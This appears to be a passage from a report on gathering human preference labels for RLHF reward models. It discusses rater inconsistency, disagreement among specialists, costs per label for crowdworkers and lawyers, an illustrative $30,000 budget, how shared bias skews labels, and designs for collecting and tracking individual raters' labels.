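People also contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many labels don't record a preference, because people will answer a question even when they have no opinion. In one dataset, a person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In another, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. One gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded version of it. On three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of people's scores differed by more than 30 points.

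A rater with a real preference can still label inconsistently. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater whose score for A is 1 higher than for B chooses A 73% of the time, and so gives the same label twice only 61% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such labels carry information. They are concerned about people who have no preference, or who respond to features the model shouldn't learn, such as wording.

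To find the least consistent raters in PluriHarms, they sorted the requests into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in an equally large random set of that rater's scores

If the ratio is close to 1, the rater's scores vary about as much within a theme as across unrelated requests. The researchers then split the raters at the median. The more consistent half rated the requests 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the less consistent half changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

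In a simulation with panels of five, 17 verdicts changed when all five raters came from the consistent half, and 11 changed when all five came from the inconsistent half. Filtering raters can therefore change what a reward model learns, but the simulation doesn't show that the new verdicts are better. The two halves seem to differ in strictness, and the ratio doesn't measure which half is right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

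The ratio can also make specialists look inconsistent when they notice real differences between items on the same theme. Two requests on one theme can differ greatly in harm, and a rater who notices this will have a high variance within the theme. Similarly, a lawyer might score one answer about eviction very highly and another very low because the second misstates the law, while a tenant who finds both fairly clear would look more consistent. Repeating identical items is a safer test of consistency than measuring variation within a theme.

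Age, education, income, politics and several psychological traits explained very little of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't avoid the problem by hiring only graduates. The researchers didn't look at raters' fields of training.

However, repeating items can't show whether raters understand the question in the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third, and each could apply their own meaning with perfect consistency.

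### Specialists change their minds too

Hiring only specialists doesn't guarantee consistent labels. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), nine specialists in language technology and IT scored business proposals for qualities such as technical validity and market size, then scored some of them again about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 25% fell by one point and 37.5% rose by one point.

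Lin and colleagues don't report how many scores they compared. All three percentages are multiples of one eighth, so there may have been as few as eight. No score moved by more than a point, and a change that small would reverse a preference label only if the two answers were nearly tied.

The specialists also seem to have differed from one another. When the researchers asked a language model to score the proposals without any information about the specialist, it matched one specialist's scores 34% of the time and another's 2%. They then edited the model to imitate each specialist. Adding the specialist's own written criteria made the match worse for seven of the nine specialists. A small model may be bad at using such criteria, or specialists may be unable to fully explain how they judge. In the second case, guidelines written by lawyers would pass on only part of what the lawyers know.

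Practising lawyers don't agree especially well either. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang and colleagues compared each lawyer's choice between two levels of quality with the majority choice of the other lawyers on the same task, and the choices matched 66% of the time. The lawyers generally read different versions of the documents, which must account for some of the disagreement. Still, this result and the frequent disagreement between MultiPref's paired experts suggest that a developer shouldn't expect a mixed panel to agree more than specialists do.

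AI tools may improve consistency as much as expertise does. Liu and colleagues took pairs that people had already labelled carefully and relabelled them in several ways. People without AI tools matched the original label on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. Language models that received similar human-labelled examples matched it on 93% and 84%. But the original raters had been allowed to use AI tools, which gives the models an advantage in this comparison.

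### What a label costs

Researchers rarely publish what they pay for preference labels. *HRLAIF* (2024) gives a price of ¥6.3 for three people to label one pair, or about 30 US cents per label. Liu and colleagues estimate $0.10 to $0.70 per pair for a team of fewer than 20 trained raters, though some of the researchers also labelled pairs without pay. Yang and colleagues valued the time of lawyers who came through a data company at $125 an hour and that of lawyers from large law firms at $1,000 an hour. Many of the lawyers worked for free, so these rates are estimates of what their time was worth.

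Other kinds of annotation give an idea of hourly rates and annotators' qualifications. *Multi-Review Fusion-in-Context* (2024) reports paying crowdworkers 70 cents for a four-minute task, or $10.50 an hour. For *MRMR* (2025), a test of how well search systems find expert material, people checked questions in their university subject. For *ExpertQA* (2023), Malaviya, Lee and colleagues recruited people from 32 fields, including law, with a formal education and at least three years' work experience in their field. Recruiters have been advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

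| Who did the work | Hourly rate | Time per item | Cost per item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raters in *HRLAIF* | not given | not given | about $0.30 |
| Skywork's trained raters | not given | 10 seconds to 5 minutes | $0.10 to $0.70 |
| Crowdworkers | $10.50 | 4 minutes | $0.70 |
| People with a matching university subject | $7 | 10 minutes | $1.17 |
| Experts with three years' experience | $15 | 13.8 minutes | $3.46 |
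| Lawyers from a data company | $125 | 1.9 minutes | $4 |
| Lawyers at the advertised rate | $400 | 1.9 minutes (assumed) | $13 |
| Lawyers from large firms | $1,000 | 1.9 minutes | $32 |

Raters' pay depends on more than their expertise. The people with a matching university subject earned less per hour than the crowdworkers because the researchers based their pay on teaching assistants' wages at their universities. Someone with legal training could have joined the *ExpertQA* project for $15 an hour, while a partner at a large firm might charge nearly 70 times as much. A developer therefore has to decide what kind of lawyer the task needs, since most tenancy questions, for example, probably don't require a corporate partner.

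The 1.9 minutes is also a median, and some comparisons took much longer. Yang and colleagues valued all the lawyers' time at $48,500. That averages about $16 per comparison or rubric score, although rubric scores usually took more than twice as long as comparisons.

### An illustrative budget

Cheap labels save money only if they are accurate enough. If each correct label counts as +1 and each wrong one as −1, a rater who is right with probability p averages 2p − 1, which is zero for someone who guesses. The random error in the average of n labels shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so the ratio of signal to error grows with (2p − 1)√n. Squaring this gives n(2p − 1)², so each label adds information of about (2p − 1)².

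A hypothetical developer has $30,000 to spend on labels. A lawyer charges $10 per label and is right 80% of the time, and a non-lawyer charges $1.50 per label.

| Rater | Accuracy | Labels for $30,000 | Information per label | Total information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lawyer | 80% | 3,000 | 0.36 | 1,080 |
| Non-lawyer | 65% | 20,000 | 0.09 | 1,800 |
| Less accurate non-lawyer | 55% | 20,000 | 0.01 | 200 |

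Non-lawyers who are right 65% of the time provide 1.7 times as much information per dollar as lawyers. If they are right only 55% of the time, they provide less than a fifth as much. The two groups provide equal information per dollar when non-lawyers are right about 62% of the time, or about 64% after allowing for the lower variance of accurate raters' labels. A developer would need a careful pilot to tell whether non-lawyers are right 60% or 65% of the time, but the result could determine how to spend the whole budget.

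The lawyers' price matters just as much. At $4 a label, the same $30,000 would buy 2,700 units of information from lawyers, far more than from the non-lawyers. At $32 a label, it would buy about 340. The 80% accuracy assumed for lawyers may also be too high, since the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* chose the version that was meant to be better only 67% of the time.

By this calculation, the developer would do best to spend the whole budget on whichever group provides more units per dollar. Splitting the money equally between lawyers and the more accurate non-lawyers yields 1,440 units, halfway between the two totals. The case for a mixed panel depends on the possibility that the groups make different mistakes or are good at judging different things, which the formula leaves out.

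### Why shared bias defeats the arithmetic

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, so they cancel out as labels accumulate. Suppose instead that the right answer depends on a legal deadline in one pair out of five. Non-lawyers choose correctly in 75% of the other pairs but only 25% of the deadline pairs, because they find deadlines off-putting and don't know they matter. Their overall accuracy is still 65%.

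Of the 20,000 labels that $30,000 buys, 4,000 now concern deadlines, and 3,000 of those favour the wrong answer. Doubling the budget would produce 6,000 wrong labels out of 8,000. With either budget, the reward model would learn a gap of about −1.1, scoring answers with deadlines as worse, and the extra labels would only make that estimate more precise. The formula treats these labels as being as informative as the others because squaring 2p − 1 removes the minus sign.

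Adding some lawyers wouldn't necessarily help. If the developer spends equally on lawyers and non-lawyers, lawyers supply 300 labels on deadline pairs and non-lawyers supply 2,000, and only 32% of the pooled labels are right. Lawyers would have to provide more than 45% of the labels on these pairs for most of them to be right. It would be far cheaper to have only lawyers label these pairs.

A bigger budget for lawyers would likewise reinforce any bias that lawyers share, such as a preference for long answers.

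### Ways to collect the labels

Having both groups label every pair shows the most about how they differ. MultiPref uses this design, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that its raters also judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately. At the prices above, $30,000 would cover about 2,600 pairs with one label from each group ($11.50 per pair), or about 1,300 pairs with two from each ($23 per pair).

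Overall agreement will probably look poor under this design, because it reflects both differences between the groups and inconsistency within them. The developer can separate the two by collecting two labels from each group. Full overlap therefore suits a pilot of perhaps 300 pairs, which would cost $6,900, but it would be expensive for a whole dataset.

Another option is to have lawyers compare the law in the two answers and tenants compare their clarity, so that each group judges only what it can judge well. This also costs $11.50 per pair. Raters should agree more on each question, since it is narrower and they have similar knowledge. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend replacing broad words like "helpful" with specific criteria for much the same reason. Separating the questions also prevents tenants from outvoting lawyers on deadlines.

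The developer still has to weigh clarity against legal accuracy. Some pairs also need two labels on the same question so that agreement can be measured. The developer would be wise to ask only a few questions, since lawyers in *JudgmentBench* took a median of 4.7 minutes to score one document against a detailed rubric, compared with 1.9 minutes to choose between two.

The cheapest arrangement is for non-lawyers to label every pair and for lawyers to check a selection. If lawyers check one pair in ten, the cost falls to $2.50 per pair, and $30,000 covers 12,000 pairs. The most useful measure of agreement is how often the lawyers overturn the original label. With 1,200 checks and a true rate of 10%, the margin of error would be about 1.7 percentage points. For a topic with only 60 checks, it would be nearly 8 points, so a developer could easily miss a serious problem with that topic.

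A developer who sends lawyers only the pairs on which the non-lawyers disagree will miss biases that the non-lawyers share. If every tenant prefers the answer without the deadline, no lawyer will see that pair. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a project on hate speech on TikTok, describes a better approach, in which one expert relabelled 120 of 1,200 items without seeing the crowdworkers' labels. The crowdworkers had been unanimous on 81 of those 120. For legal answers, the developer could also send lawyers every pair in which a legal rule might decide which answer is better.

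Simply adding the lawyers' labels to the pool would achieve little, because they would make up only 9% of it. They are more useful for correcting the pairs the lawyers checked, finding the topics non-lawyers mislabel, and deciding how much to trust the remaining labels.

In Liu and colleagues' study, raters gave priority to pairs with an objective answer and little controversy, and discarded pairs they couldn't decide. This saves money and produces cleaner labels, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not fully capture minority preferences.

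A developer can also concentrate spending on hard cases by paying for more opinions only when experts disagree. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a procedure in which senior experts set the standards and other experts apply them. When reasonable experts still disagree deeply, a larger group of experts decides under the same guidelines. The membership of this group matters when the panel is mixed, because a group of only lawyers would settle disputes about clarity as well as law.

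### Keeping track of who gave each label

All these designs depend on keeping the individual labels. Zhang and colleagues could study the causes of disagreement only because the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 teams let them release each rater's judgments, which earlier versions of the datasets had combined. Jha observes that researchers normally mention their choice of rater pool in an appendix and then ignore it.

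Combining labels can also discard one person's view by accident. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) examines a multilingual benchmark in which two people judged each prompt and a third judgment sometimes followed. When the two disagreed and there was no third judgment, the official label was the first person's in 98.7% of cases. This affected 10.6% of all prompts and 16.5% of those in Arabic, and users could not detect it from the published labels. If the first person were always a lawyer and the second always a tenant, a developer could pay for a mixed panel and train almost entirely on the lawyers' opinions.

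To avoid this, the developer should store each original label with an anonymous code for the rater, the rater's field of training and the exact question asked. Repeating some items is also worthwhile. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating at least 15 to 20 items per rater, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat so that raters don't remember their answers. If repeats make up 5% of the work, each rater has to label 300 to 400 pairs. For the 3,000 labels from lawyers in the budget above, the repeats would add $1,500.
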